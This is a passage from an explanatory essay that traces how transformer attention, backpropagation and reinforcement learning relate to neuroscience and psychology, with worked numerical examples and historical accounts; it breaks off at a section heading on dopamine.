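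In "cats chase mice", suppose d is 4 and the query for "chase" gives matches of 4 with "cats", 0 with "chase" itself and 2 with "mice". Dividing by √4 gives 2, 0 and 1, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The output for "chase" is therefore mostly the value of "cats", with some of "mice", which gives later layers information about who is chasing whom.

Dividing by √d is another remedy for vanishing gradients. In a real transformer, d was 64, and matches between random queries and keys of that length typically vary by about 8. If one of two matches exceeds the other by 8, the softmax gives it 99.97% of the weight, and the softmax's slope almost disappears. Dividing by √64, or 8, reduces the difference to 1 and the weight to 73%.

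Vaswani and colleagues gave three reasons for preferring self-attention to recurrence, all computational. The most important was that self-attention can process words in parallel. A recurrent network must process the first forty-nine words before the fiftieth, whereas a self-attention layer can process all fifty at once, which suits GPUs. Self-attention also makes distant words easier to connect, because a signal between the first and last words passes through one step instead of dozens. Finally, self-attention needs fewer operations for short sequences. For n words with d numbers each, the number of operations grows as n²d for self-attention and nd² for recurrence. With 50 words and 512 numbers per word, that is about 1.3 million against 13 million. The advantage disappears at 512 words, and at 5,000 words self-attention needs about ten times as many operations as recurrence.

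The standard transformer scored 27.3 BLEU on English–German translation after 12 hours of training on eight GPUs. Google's recurrent system had scored 24.6 with about seven times as much computation. Parallel processing cannot fully explain the improvement, because a convolutional network without recurrence, which also processed words in parallel, had scored only 25.2 with about three times the transformer's computation. The transformer also used skip connections, layer normalisation, rectifiers and dropout. Vaswani and colleagues did not test an otherwise identical network with recurrence, so their results are better evidence for the whole design than for attention alone.

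### Several heads and a code for position

Averaging can blur information that should stay separate, such as which word is a verb's subject and which is its object. The transformer therefore runs several copies of attention side by side, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. The standard version has eight heads, each producing 64 numbers, and joins their results into a list of 512. Vaswani and colleagues found that the weights in some heads seemed to follow grammar, such as strong links from "its" to the noun it referred to.

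"Attention Is All You Need" varied the number of heads while keeping computation constant. A model with one head scored 24.9 BLEU, models with eight or sixteen scored 25.8, and a model with thirty-two scored 25.4. Several heads therefore help, but a transformer with a single head still translates fairly well.

Self-attention also ignores word order. On its own, it would give the same three outputs for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", only in a different order. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a "positional encoding" to each word, made of sines and cosines with wavelengths from about 6 words to about 63,000. The sine and cosine with the shortest wavelength are (0, 1) at position 0, (0.84, 0.54) at position 1 and (0.91, −0.42) at position 2. They chose these waves because shifting by a fixed number of words changes the encoding in a regular way, which they expected would help the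 network learn relative positions. Encodings learned in training scored almost the same, 25.7 BLEU instead of 25.8.

None of these choices has a recorded link to the brain, and the paper cites no neuroscience. The transformer came from engineering, although its central operation descends from a method partly inspired by a memory of translating.

### What psychologists mean by attention

In psychology, attention means that the brain favours some of the information reaching it, depending on what the person expects or is trying to do, and processes the rest less thoroughly. People use it to follow one voice in a noisy room. The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano of UCLA points out in The Transmitter that transformers instead calculate how strongly every pair of words is related.

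Bahdanau's version was closer to human attention. It used one set of weights over the source words for each word of the translation. The weights added up to 1, so giving more weight to one source word left less for the others. Bengio described this as a budget. The decoder's state, which reflected the translation so far, determined the weights, much as a translator's place in the text determines where they look next.

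The transformer still gives each word a fixed total of attention weight to divide among the words in the text, but it does so separately in each head and layer. With 50 words and eight heads, a single layer has 400 of these totals, and the standard encoder has six layers. Every word can draw on every other word at the same time, so the scarcity that makes human attention necessary is mostly gone. In both human attention and the transformer, more relevant information has more influence, but this is also true of a search engine.

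### Is the transformer a counterexample to NeuroAI?

Buonomano's comparison comes from his essay "The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence", which The Transmitter had published by January 2025. He argues more broadly that AI and neuroscience are diverging, as computer science and neuroscience did after von Neumann, and uses the transformer as his main example. Around 2015, recurrent networks looked like the way forward for speech and language, partly because brains also rely on recurrent connections. Two years later the transformer, which was both powerful and "un-brain-like", changed the field's direction.

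Buonomano's main evidence is the difference in how brains and transformers handle time. Activity in a brain circuit changes continuously, and those changes carry information about how long ago something happened. A transformer receives a numbered list of words and has no internal clock. Buonomano notes that ChatGPT could not wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it ran a separate program to time the delay. Transformers also lack the usual kind of working memory, because they add each new word to the input and process the longer text again. In practice, programs usually store the keys and values of earlier words, which saves time without changing the answers.

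He adds that attention would be hard for neurons to implement. Most operations in a neural network multiply activities by weights, which can represent synapses, but attention multiplies queries by keys, which are both activities.

These are good arguments that the transformer does not resemble the brain, but the break with neuroscience in 2017 was less sharp than they imply. Buonomano's list of earlier ideas from neuroscience includes max pooling and dropout, but the evidence that they came from neuroscience is poor. The LSTM, which transformers largely replaced, also came from engineering, so much of the change in 2017 was from one engineering design to another.

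Buonomano is also more cautious about the future than his essay's title suggests. He told Paul Middlebrooks, in *Dean Buonomano explores the concept of time in neuroscience and physics* (2025), that he was "agnostic" about whether AI would need neuroscience for its next advances. He mentions in the essay that the transformer's high energy use has revived interest in recurrent designs.

Zador's view carries extra weight because he is one of the leading advocates of NeuroAI, the programme that seeks advances in AI from neuroscience. In an interview with Middlebrooks, *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (2024), he called transformers "almost a counter-example to the successes of NeuroAI". He said they bore very little resemblance to anything he expected to find in a brain, and attributed their success mainly to how well they suit GPUs. He also admitted to a wrong guess,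 though a reasonable one given how animals learn. Until the week he tried ChatGPT, he had insisted that no language model could be any good without "grounding", meaning some connection between words and the physical world.

### Resemblances that researchers found later

Many comparisons between attention and the brain rest on one piece of algebra. Suppose a memory stores pairs of keys and values by using Hebb's rule to connect key units to value units. If M contains the resulting connection strengths, a query q retrieves

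qM = Σ (q·k) v

where the sum runs over all the stored pairs. Each value comes back in proportion to the match between its key and the query, as in attention without the softmax. With keys of (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values of 5 and 2, for example, a query of (0.9, 0.1) retrieves 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, find this form in Teuvo Kohonen's "correlation matrix memory", one of the earliest mathematical models of its kind. Adding the softmax and the division by √d gives the transformer's formula.

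Gershman and colleagues propose that the brain also separates keys from values. They suggest that the keys are stored in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is important for memory, and the values in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. They compare this to a book, in which the index helps a reader find a subject and the pages contain the information.

Rats that had learned to expect a shock in a particular place froze only there a day later, but after a week they also froze in a different place. A brief return to the original place restored the distinction, except in rats with damage to the hippocampus. This fits the idea that the hippocampus helps find the right memory. People can also tell whether they know the answer to a trivia question faster than they can give it, as if they had matched a key without retrieving its value.

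Gershman and colleagues took the idea of keys and values from machine learning and applied it to the brain, so their work isn't evidence about where the transformer came from. It is some evidence of convergence, because neuroscientists had proposed that the hippocampus works like an index in the 1980s, long before transformers and without the engineers' design. But a transformer computes new keys and values from each text it processes, while the brain's would have to last for years.

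Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, trained a modified transformer to predict the next object it would see as it moved through a grid. If it saw a cat, went north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig, then a step west should bring it back to the cat. The model can reliably predict the cat on its first trip around this loop only if it has learned that the four steps cancel out.

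Whittington and colleagues made the transformer's queries and keys depend only on position and its values only on the objects. They also replaced the fixed waves with a position code that the network updated after every step, using separate learned weights for each direction. Some units in this code came to resemble grid cells, neurons near the hippocampus that fire at regularly spaced locations. Others resembled the hippocampus's place cells, which fire in particular spots. The researchers then showed that retrieval in the Tolman–Eichenbaum Machine, an existing model of the hippocampus, reduces to almost the same formula as attention.

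Whittington and colleagues say that engineers developed the transformer "without the brain in mind", so they are claiming that the two designs converged. To get the match, they had to modify the transformer with a recurrent position code, which restored a version of the recurrence that Vaswani and colleagues had removed. Gershman and colleagues note that ordinary fixed codes would not have produced the brain-like cells. The algebra links attention to a model of the hippocampus but doesn't show that the model is right. Whittington and colleagues also mention that people with severe damage to the hippocampus can still speak and understand well, so it is unlikely to be where the brain processes language.

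Leo Kozachkov and colleagues, whose work Gershman and colleagues describe, proposed that cells could carry out attention with the help of astrocytes, star-shaped cells that surround many synapses and are not neurons. In Kozachkov's model, the astrocytes calculate the match between the query and the keys, then strengthen or weaken the synapses accordingly. This answers, in theory, Buonomano's objection about multiplying two sets of activities. It makes attention more biologically plausible, but showing that brains use such a circuit would take recordings from real astrocytes.

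Others have suggested further matches. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) compares the transformer to the hippocampus in function but not in anatomy. A book extract in The Transmitter proposes that the basal ganglia, which help to select and sequence actions, could act like attention with several heads. Whittington and colleagues suggest that the language areas of the cortex may also work like a transformer. The same operation seems to fit the hippocampus, astrocytes, the basal ganglia and the language areas, most likely because retrieving information by relevance is useful almost anywhere. A resemblance to any one of them is therefore weak evidence that the brain uses the transformer's method.

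## Was backpropagation taken from the brain, and do more brain-like learning rules work as well?

Convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers all learn their weights through backpropagation. It is the most important part of the training method, so its origin matters a lot in judging how much of AI comes from the brain. Most of the people who discovered it were working on control, rounding errors or circuits, although one of them credits Sigmund Freud. Neuroscientists have long doubted that a brain could do the same calculation. The learning rules they find more plausible work on small problems, but most do worse than backpropagation on large ones.

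### The chain rule through two weights

The smallest network with a hidden unit has two weights. The input x reaches the hidden unit through w₁, and the hidden unit's output h reaches the output unit through w₂. Without biases or activation functions,

h = w₁x

y = w₂h

E = (y − t)²

where t is the right answer and E is the squared error. Suppose x is 2, w₁ is 0.5, w₂ is 3 and t is 2. Then h is 1, y is 3 and the error is 1.

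Backpropagation starts at the output, where the slope of the error with respect to y is 2(y − t) = 2. Since w₂ affects y in proportion to h, its slope is 2 × 1 = 2. The hidden unit affects y in proportion to w₂, so the slope with respect to h is 2 × 3 = 6. The weight w₁ affects h in proportion to x, so its slope is 6 × 2 = 12. With a step size of 0.01, w₂ becomes 2.98 and w₁ becomes 0.38. The output falls to about 2.26 and the error to about 0.07.

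A simpler way to find the slopes is to nudge one weight, see whether the error falls, and move on to the next. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, call this the "twiddle" algorithm. A network with a million weights would need about a million trial runs to find every slope once. Backpropagation finds them all in one backward pass, because it calculates a slope for each unit and reuses it for every weight leading into that unit. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, quotes the mathematician Phil Wolfe as observing that calculating a function together with all its slopes usually takes about 1.5 times as much computation as calculating the function alone, however many variables it has.

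### Control theory and rounding errors

Control theorists already had a close relative of backpropagation in the 1950s, according to the web essay *backstory of backpropagation*. Their adjoint method helps to plan, for example, how hard to press a car's accelerator at each moment of a journey, given a combined penalty for using fuel and missing the destination. It works back from the end of the journey, calculating at each moment how much a small change in the car's position or speed would alter the final penalty. Replacing the moments with a network's layers and the pedal settings with its weights gives backpropagation.

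Griewank connects this mathematics to the control theory of Lev Pontryagin and lists several people who independently found the discrete version. Chemical engineers used it in the mid-1960s for models of industrial processes, and others used it in the same decade to improve electronic circuits. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, said it came to him on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park in 1970.

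Linnainmaa wanted to know how rounding errors build up in a long calculation. His method works backwards through the steps to calculate how strongly each intermediate result affects the final answer. In the network above, y changes three times as much as h, so a rounding error of 0.001 in h would shift y by 0.003. He did not promote the method as an efficient way to calculate slopes, and he published it in English only in 1976. Programmers now call the general technique reverse-mode automatic differentiation, and the survey *Automatic Differentiation* (2015) describes it as a generalisation of backpropagation.

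All this work came from engineering, and there is no record that biology played a part. But these discoverers were not trying to train neural networks, and few of the people trying to do so had heard of them.

### Werbos and Freud

Paul Werbos wanted to build something like a brain. He told the story in a blog post, *How Freud Gave Us Backpropagation and Links to Jung* (2025). As a schoolboy he learned Freud's ideas from a friend whose father was a neurologist. In Werbos's summary of Freud, if experience creates a forward association from neuron A to neuron B, a corresponding "psychic energy" flows backwards from B to A. In 1964 a summer employer had him study Hebb's book. Werbos decided that Hebb's learning rule could not match even simple linear regression and that he needed derivatives, which he already associated with Freud's backward flow.

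Werbos put the method into a thesis proposal at Harvard in 1972. His committee told him to prove some theorems and find a practical use, and he finished the thesis in 1974. He applied the method to a model of nationalism that the political scientist Karl Deutsch had failed to get working with a series of graduate students. "First, it was Freud, then it was an algorithm, and then it was mathematics," Werbos said in Mind Matters News' *Dr. Paul Werbos* (2021).

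Werbos gave this account decades after the event, and he has an interest in establishing that he was first. But his account has been fairly stable. In a 1993 interview that *backstory of backpropagation* quotes, he already said that he had translated Freud into mathematics and that the basic ideas appeared in his 1968 article. An article from before the method existed would be much better evidence than any interview.

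Freud was probably a real influence on Werbos, but one of several. Werbos has also named others, including Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, and von Neumann. *Generalization of Backpropagation with Application to a Recurrent Gas Market Model* (Werbos, 1988) seems to count against Freud's influence, because it places the roots of backpropagation in numerical analysis and statistics. However, Werbos was writing about an energy model for a technical journal, where it would have been odd to mention Freud.

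Psychoanalysis loosely inspired Werbos's route to backpropagation. Freud had studied neurons as a medical student, but his idea of psychic energy was speculative, and nobody had recorded it passing between cells. Werbos took from it the idea of a signal that travels backwards along an association, and used calculus to work out how much each connection should receive.

### How the all-or-none neuron got in the way

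Ideas about real neurons may have delayed backpropagation. The method needs each unit's output to have a usable slope. The output of McCulloch and Pitts's all-or-none neuron jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so a small change in a weight usually doesn't affect the output.

Rosenblatt used the phrase "back-propagating error correction" in 1962 for a procedure that tried to train both layers of a perceptron. His units were all-or-none, so he used rules of thumb to assign errors to the hidden ones. Bernard Widrow, an engineer who trained single units by gradient descent in the early 1960s, never managed to train two layers either, and later blamed the units' sharp thresholds. When Werbos proposed smooth units to Minsky in the early 1970s, he recalls, Minsky replied that "everybody knows a neuron is a 1-0 spike generator" and that nobody would believe two non-biologists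 who said otherwise. To support his case for smooth units, Werbos had brought recordings from a neurophysiology textbook that showed spikes arriving in volleys of varying strength.

*backstory of backpropagation* collects these recollections and offers guesses about why researchers in the 1960s missed the method. It ranks bad luck first and the all-or-none neuron second. The machines did use step functions, which supports the guess about the neuron.

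David Rumelhart, a psychologist, worked out his version of backpropagation in 1982. Stanford HAI reports that Hinton had suggested making error reduction an explicit objective and deriving a procedure from it. Rumelhart began with Widrow's rule for a single layer, extended it to several layers by pretending the units were linear, and then put in sigmoids.

Hinton at first told Rumelhart that backpropagation would get stuck in poor solutions, and he kept working on the Boltzmann machine, a network of random on–off units. Each connection in it changes according to how often the two units it joins are active together, measured once with the right answer supplied and once without. This uses only local information, and Hinton remembered thinking, "That must be how the brain works." But the rule subtracts one noisy measurement from the other, which made learning very slow. Terrence Sejnowski, who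 had worked on the Boltzmann machine with Hinton, found backpropagation about ten times faster. When Hinton eventually asked his students to program backpropagation, they refused, partly because they thought real neurons cannot send each other real numbers, so he wrote the program himself in a weekend.

In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams derived backpropagation from the chain rule and cited four works, none of them experimental neuroscience. In one test, a network learned facts such as who Colin's aunts were from two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, it got the other four right. Some of its hidden units came to represent a person's nationality, generation or branch of the family, although the input didn't include this information.

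Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that backpropagation, in its current form, was "not a plausible model of learning in brains", and suggested looking for more biologically plausible ways to do gradient descent. Their interest in how people think explains why they wanted to train hidden units, but the method came from engineering.

### Why a brain could not easily do it

Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA before turning to neuroscience, complained in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989) that most such networks were "unrealistic in important respects". His best-known objection to backpropagation was that information would have to travel rapidly along the axon from the synapses back to the cell that sent the signal, whereas axons normally carry spikes in the other direction.

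A second set of fibres could carry the errors back, but this raises the problem of weight transport. In the example above, the correction to w₁ required multiplying by w₂, which was 3, so the returning fibre would also need a strength of 3 and would have to change whenever w₂ did. As with weight sharing in convolutional networks, no known mechanism keeps the separate synapses equal.

Timing is another difficulty. Backpropagation first sends activity forwards, stores it, and then sends errors back without changing the stored activity. A brain receives new input all the time and would have to keep the two kinds of signal apart. Errors can also be positive or negative, because an output can be too high or too low, but a firing rate cannot fall below zero.

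Some experiments have found signals moving backwards. Newswise (1997) described work at the University of California, San Diego, on networks of three neurons from the hippocampus. When the researchers weakened a neuron's output synapse, the weakening spread back to its input synapse. Mu-ming Poo said they had deliberately named this "back propagation" after the algorithm. But the algorithm requires each synapse to quickly get its own correction, with the right size and sign. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues later judged backward signals of this kind too slow.

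### Learning rules a brain might use

Hebb's rule, which adjusts a connection by the product of the activities at its two ends, is the oldest alternative to backpropagation and the most biologically realistic. Marblestone and colleagues describe this kind of plasticity as well established in real synapses. Some versions of the rule can find the main directions along which inputs vary, but the basic rule does not use the error in the network's output. If an outcome always equals the first of two inputs, each +1 or −1, and the second input agrees with the first nine times out of ten, the average product with the outcome is 1 for the first input and 0.8 for the second. Linear regression gives the useless second input no weight, but Hebb's rule gives it 80% as much as the first, which was Werbos's complaint in 1964.

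Feedback alignment, which Lillicrap and colleagues published in 2016, avoids weight transport by sending the error back through fixed random weights unrelated to the forward weights. Suppose the input x and target t are both 1, the forward weights w₁ and w₂ start at 0, and the feedback weight is −1. The output is 0, so the slope of the error at the output is −2. The hidden unit receives −2 × −1 = 2, and with a step size of 0.1, w₁ falls to −0.2. On the next pass, the hidden unit's value h is −0.2, so w₂ falls to −0.04. Both forward weights are now negative, so their product is positive and the output rises toward the target. Because w₂ now has the same sign as the feedback weight, the feedback from then on changes w₁ in the direction that reduces the error.

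Target propagation sends back a desired activity instead of an error. A second set of connections learns to reverse each layer, estimating what input would produce a given output. In the first example, w₂ was 3 and the right answer was 2, so the reverse connection would set the hidden unit a target of about 0.67. Its actual activity was 1, so w₁ would shrink to bring it closer to the target. This works less well when a layer loses information, because no connection can then reverse it exactly. Difference target propagation, a later version, partly corrects for the inexact reversal.

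Predictive coding has the clearest biological background of these newer rules, since it grew out of models of the visual cortex. Each layer tries to predict the activity of the next, and the network first adjusts its activities and only then its weights. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, write the quantity it lowers as a sum of squared prediction errors. For the two-weight network this is

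F = ½(h − w₁x)² + ½(t − w₂h)²

The output is now fixed at the right answer, 2, and h is free to change. F is smallest when h is 0.7, a compromise between the 1 predicted from the input and the 0.67 that would give the right answer. This leaves prediction errors of −0.3 at the hidden unit and −0.1 at the output. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error at its output end times the activity at its input end, which gives −0.3 × 2 = −0.6 for w₁ and −0.1 × 0.7 = −0.07 for w₂. Backpropagation would also have lowered both weights, and w₁ much more than w₂.

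Predictive coding changes weights using only local information, which removes one objection. Another remains, because the basic version still needs backward weights that match the forward ones. The hidden unit can settle at 0.7 only if it receives the output's prediction error multiplied by w₂.

Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Bengio published in 2017, uses a network whose connections are equally strong in both directions. The network settles first with only the input fixed, then again with the output nudged slightly towards the right answer. Each time, the learning rule multiplies the activities of each pair of connected units. The weight between them changes in proportion to the second product minus the first, divided by the strength of the nudge. If two units settle at 0.5 and 0.8 and then at 0.52 and 0.85, the product rises by 0.042, from 0.40 to 0.442. With a nudge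 of 0.1, the weight grows in proportion to 0.42. The Boltzmann machine also compares two phases, but equilibrium propagation does so without the random noise that Hinton had been unable to overcome.

### What happened when researchers scaled them up

In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested feedback alignment and variants of target propagation on progressively harder images. Many of these methods did well on handwritten digits but badly on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The team mostly used networks with local connections but no weight sharing, to keep the architecture biologically plausible too. On ImageNet, such a network got about 71% of the test images wrong when trained with backpropagation, about 93% with feedback alignment, and 98% or more with the target propagation variants,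 compared with 99.9% for random guessing.

Part of this gap came from the backward weights. In 2019 Mohamed Akrout and colleagues let the feedback connections learn to match the forward ones without copying them, and their method performed nearly as well as backpropagation on ImageNet. So a rule with more biologically plausible parts can work on a hard task. But this rule succeeded by getting closer to backpropagation, and it didn't solve the problems of timing and signed errors.

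Predictive coding made progress in 2025. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reports results comparable to backpropagation's in convolutional networks with more than seven layers. The tests used small colour photographs in 10 or 100 categories, and the networks followed the plain design that Simonyan and Zisserman introduced in 2014.

Innocenti and colleagues trained much deeper networks, with up to 128 layers. In ordinary predictive coding networks, the starting activities shrink or explode as layers are added, a problem similar to one that skip connections and normalisation had eased in networks trained by backpropagation. The activities also become harder to settle, because some have to move much further than others. Innocenti and colleagues stabilised the starting activities by using skip connections and dividing the signals by amounts that depend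 on the network's width and depth. A 128-layer network then reached about 98% accuracy on handwritten digits after five passes through the training images, a fifth as many as the best earlier predictive coding benchmark had needed. It reached about 89% on small pictures of clothing.

These results are good for predictive coding but ordinary for machine learning. The deepest network had 512 units in each layer and roughly 34 million weights, yet its 2% error rate on the digits was worse than the 1.43% that Glorot and colleagues had reported in 2011 with three hidden layers. The experiment was meant to test depth rather than accuracy, and classifying the digits does not require a deep network. The method also adjusted the units' activities 128 times before each change of weights, whereas backpropagation needs one forward pass and one backward pass. Innocenti and colleagues left convolutional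 networks, transformers and any saving in computation to future work.

The scaling that made this possible came from engineering. Innocenti and colleagues adapted it from other researchers' work on networks trained by backpropagation. They proved that in a linear network much wider than it is deep, their version of predictive coding calculates the same slopes as backpropagation. Their deepest networks learned despite being outside that range, so predictive coding may not have to imitate backpropagation exactly. Still, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, a thesis from October 2025, describes the main challenge for local learning rules as training very deep networks on large datasets such as ImageNet, "let alone" language models.

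Researchers still have reasons to look for alternatives to backpropagation. Backpropagation has to go through the layers in order, while local rules could in principle update them all at once, perhaps on non-digital chips. The psychologist Jay McClelland told Stanford HAI that language models need about 100,000 times more data than a person does to learn a language, and he partly blamed backpropagation. But learning from less data is a different goal from learning with local information, and the tests above measured neither speed on special chips nor the amount of data needed. They show only that biologically plausible rules can sometimes perform about as well as backpropagation on modest tasks.

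### Could the brain be approximating backpropagation?

Lillicrap, Hinton and colleagues replied to the old objections in *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), without arguing that the brain runs the algorithm literally. They proposed that feedback connections change the activity of neurons lower down, and that the difference between a neuron's activity with and without this feedback determines how its synapses change. Because this difference can be negative, it can represent errors of either sign, which a firing rate alone cannot do. In the predictive coding example, the hidden unit moved from 1 to 0.7, and this change of −0.3 determined the correction to w₁.

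Marblestone and colleagues argued in 2016 that several circuits of this general kind are compatible with what is known about the brain. They also thought purely local rules such as Hebb's were unlikely to explain how well brains learn. These arguments give reason to doubt Crick's conclusion, but they show only that a brain could do something similar. To show that a brain does this, experimenters would have to find synapses changing in step with such differences while an animal learns.

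If Lillicrap and colleagues are right, evolution and engineers converged on backpropagation, and engineers reached it before neuroscientists recognised it in the brain. Current AI would then be more like the brain than it looks, but neuroscience still wouldn't be the source of backpropagation. *Distinctive properties of biological neural networks and recent advances in bottom-up approaches* (2023) says that replacing parts of an artificial network with biological counterparts generally does not improve it. Learning rules have so far fitted that pattern. This counts against the view that biology is a better guide to training than to architecture, because the learning rule is central to any training method. Evidence for that view would have to come from the training data, schedule or objective instead.

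## Did reinforcement learning come from neuroscience or from psychology?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. Unlike LeCun's network, which learned from labelled digits, the program is not given the right answers. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its weights to collect more reward in future. The reward defines the objective, and the program's actions determine what data it learns from, so reinforcement learning is a good place to look for biological influence on training methods. Biology influenced it a great deal, mostly through psychologists who watched animals behave. Recordings from neurons became important later, mainly to neuroscientists.

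### Learning from the next prediction

Reward often arrives long after the actions that led to it. A draughts player can lose because of a mistake made thirty moves earlier. Temporal-difference (TD) learning deals with the delay by predicting future reward and correcting each prediction with the one that follows, without waiting for the final outcome.

*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, temporal-difference (TD) learning immediately raises the forecast for days like Monday, to 52.5% with a step size of 0.1. A conventional method waits until Saturday to adjust that forecast, and lowers it if Saturday is dry.

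The rule has two parts:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) changes by α × δ

V(now) is the total future reward the program predicts from its current situation, and r is the reward it receives on this step. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The step size is α. The error, δ, is positive when things go better than predicted and negative when they go worse.

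Suppose an animal or a program repeatedly sees a light, hears a tone and presses a lever, which delivers a drop of juice worth 1. All predictions start at 0, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5.

| Trial | Error at light | Error at tone | Error at lever | Predictions afterwards (light, tone, lever) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0, 0.23, 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10, 0.45, 0.88 |

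On the second trial, the error at the tone is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. The tone has never come directly before juice, but it comes before the lever, which now predicts juice. The prediction moves back one step per trial until the three values settle at 0.81, 0.9 and 1 and the errors disappear.

Sutton uses a board game to show why a program might learn from a prediction even when the real outcome will soon be known. In the game, one position has led to a loss 90% of the time. A player reaches it from a new position and happens to win. A conventional method would associate the new position with winning, because the only game that included it was a win. TD learning rates the new position as bad, because it led to a position that usually leads to a loss.

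### Conditioning, draughts and control theory

In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the "Law of Effect", that animals tend to repeat responses that bring satisfaction and drop those that bring discomfort. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, trace trial-and-error learning in machines back to this line of psychology. Alan Turing's 1948 design for a "pleasure-pain system" similarly made random choices, cancelled them if pain followed and made them permanent if pleasure did. Psychological vocabulary could also be misleading, since Rosenblatt and Widrow, as Sutton and Barto point out, wrote of rewards and punishments while building machines that learned from correct answers.

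The closest psychological relative of TD learning came from experiments on conditioning, in which animals learn that one event predicts another. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound. Psychologists call this "blocking". In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained it with a formula:

change in a cue's strength = α × (reward − total prediction from all the cues present)

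If the light already predicts a reward of 1 and the reward is 1, the bracket is zero and the sound gains no value. Rescorla and Wagner treated each trial as a single moment, so their rule can't represent the order of events within it. TD learning adds the next prediction to the reward, which lets the tone in the example gain value from the lever. But the engineers Widrow and Marcian Hoff had already arrived at nearly the same formula as the psychologists Rescorla and Wagner, and published it in 1960 for training artificial units.

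Another source was a draughts program that drew little on the study of animals. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes how the program scored each position with a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces on each side. The program saved this score, then calculated a better estimate at its next turn by looking several moves ahead. Samuel called the difference "delta". If the first score was 4 and the second was 7, delta was 3, and the features that had counted in the program's favour should have had more weight. Samuel distinguished this method from the "Neural-Net Approach", which used rewards and punishments to train a randomly connected net and which he thought was far from practical.

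Samuel did take one idea from people, which was to have the program gradually forget stored positions it didn't use. He based this rule on the "frailty of human memories", but it belonged to a separate part of the program and had nothing to do with delta. According to Sutton and Barto, Samuel's inspiration apparently came from Claude Shannon, who had suggested in 1950 that a chess program might improve its own scoring. Marvin Minsky later connected Samuel's method with "secondary reinforcers", signals such as a click that become rewarding once an animal learns to associate them with food.

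Control theory supplied the mathematics. In the 1950s Richard Bellman studied how to steer a system over time and showed that correct predictions must satisfy

V(now) = average of [r + γV(next)]

The TD error is the difference between the two sides of Bellman's equation on a single occasion. Engineers usually solved the equation by working backwards in time with a complete model of the system, whereas TD learning needs only experience. Ian Witten published the simplest version of the TD rule in 1977, as part of a controller for the kind of problem Bellman studied. In 1989 Chris Watkins fully combined control theory and TD learning in Q-learning, which predicts the value of each available action.

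### Did the conditioning data produce the algorithm?

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto started from research on animal learning and a speculation about neurons. Harry Klopf, a US Air Force scientist trained in neurophysiology, thought that excitation might act as a reward for each neuron and inhibition as a punishment. Sutton was studying psychology and computer science at Stanford when he began writing to Klopf about the timing of stimuli in conditioning. He then joined Barto at the University of Massachusetts on an Air Force-funded project to assess Klopf's ideas.

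Gershman thinks animal experiments did influence reinforcement learning, but only weakly, and bases this on the order of events. Sutton and Barto published their first major paper on conditioning in 1981 and a long chapter on it in 1990. The two drew on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter used the TD algorithm. If the data had been a powerful source of inspiration, Gershman reasons, the algorithm should have appeared in 1981. Between the two publications, Sutton and Barto worked out what problem a learning machine needs to solve, and the solution turned out to explain the animals' behavior better too. This fits an online message from May 1989, in which Sutton (1989) announced the chapter as one that related TD learning, already in use in a controller that balanced a pole, to conditioning in animals.

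Sutton and Barto date the idea earlier. In their textbook, they describe the 1981 model as already based on TD learning, and trace rules driven by changes in successive predictions to papers that Sutton wrote in 1978. They write that theories of animal learning and Klopf's work strongly influenced them, and that they apparently noticed the connection with Samuel only afterwards. They may not be neutral about when they had the idea, but Sutton had already listed the 1981 model among TD models of conditioning in his 1988 paper.

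The dispute is partly about what counts as the algorithm. The 1981 rule learned from the change in a unit's output between one moment and the next, but the output mixed the effect of the food with the prediction of it. If unexpected food appears for one moment, the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back. The learning signal is therefore +1 and then −1, and the −1 undoes part of the learning. The later rule adds the reward separately and subtracts only predictions, so the signal is +1 and then 0. The 1981 rule therefore contained the central idea but lacked a clear definition of the quantity to predict.

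This supports a milder version of Gershman's argument. Studies of conditioning gave Sutton and Barto the idea of learning from changes in prediction, and they worked out how to do it properly by thinking about machines. The delay was also shorter than the gap between 1981 and 1990 suggests, because they and Charles Anderson published the pole-balancing controller in 1983. "Loose inspiration" from psychology describes their route well. Kandel's work on sea slugs interested them, but they didn't get the rule from recordings of neurons. Samuel and Witten had reached similar rules by other routes, so the method would probably have appeared without the animal studies.

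### Dopamine as a prediction error

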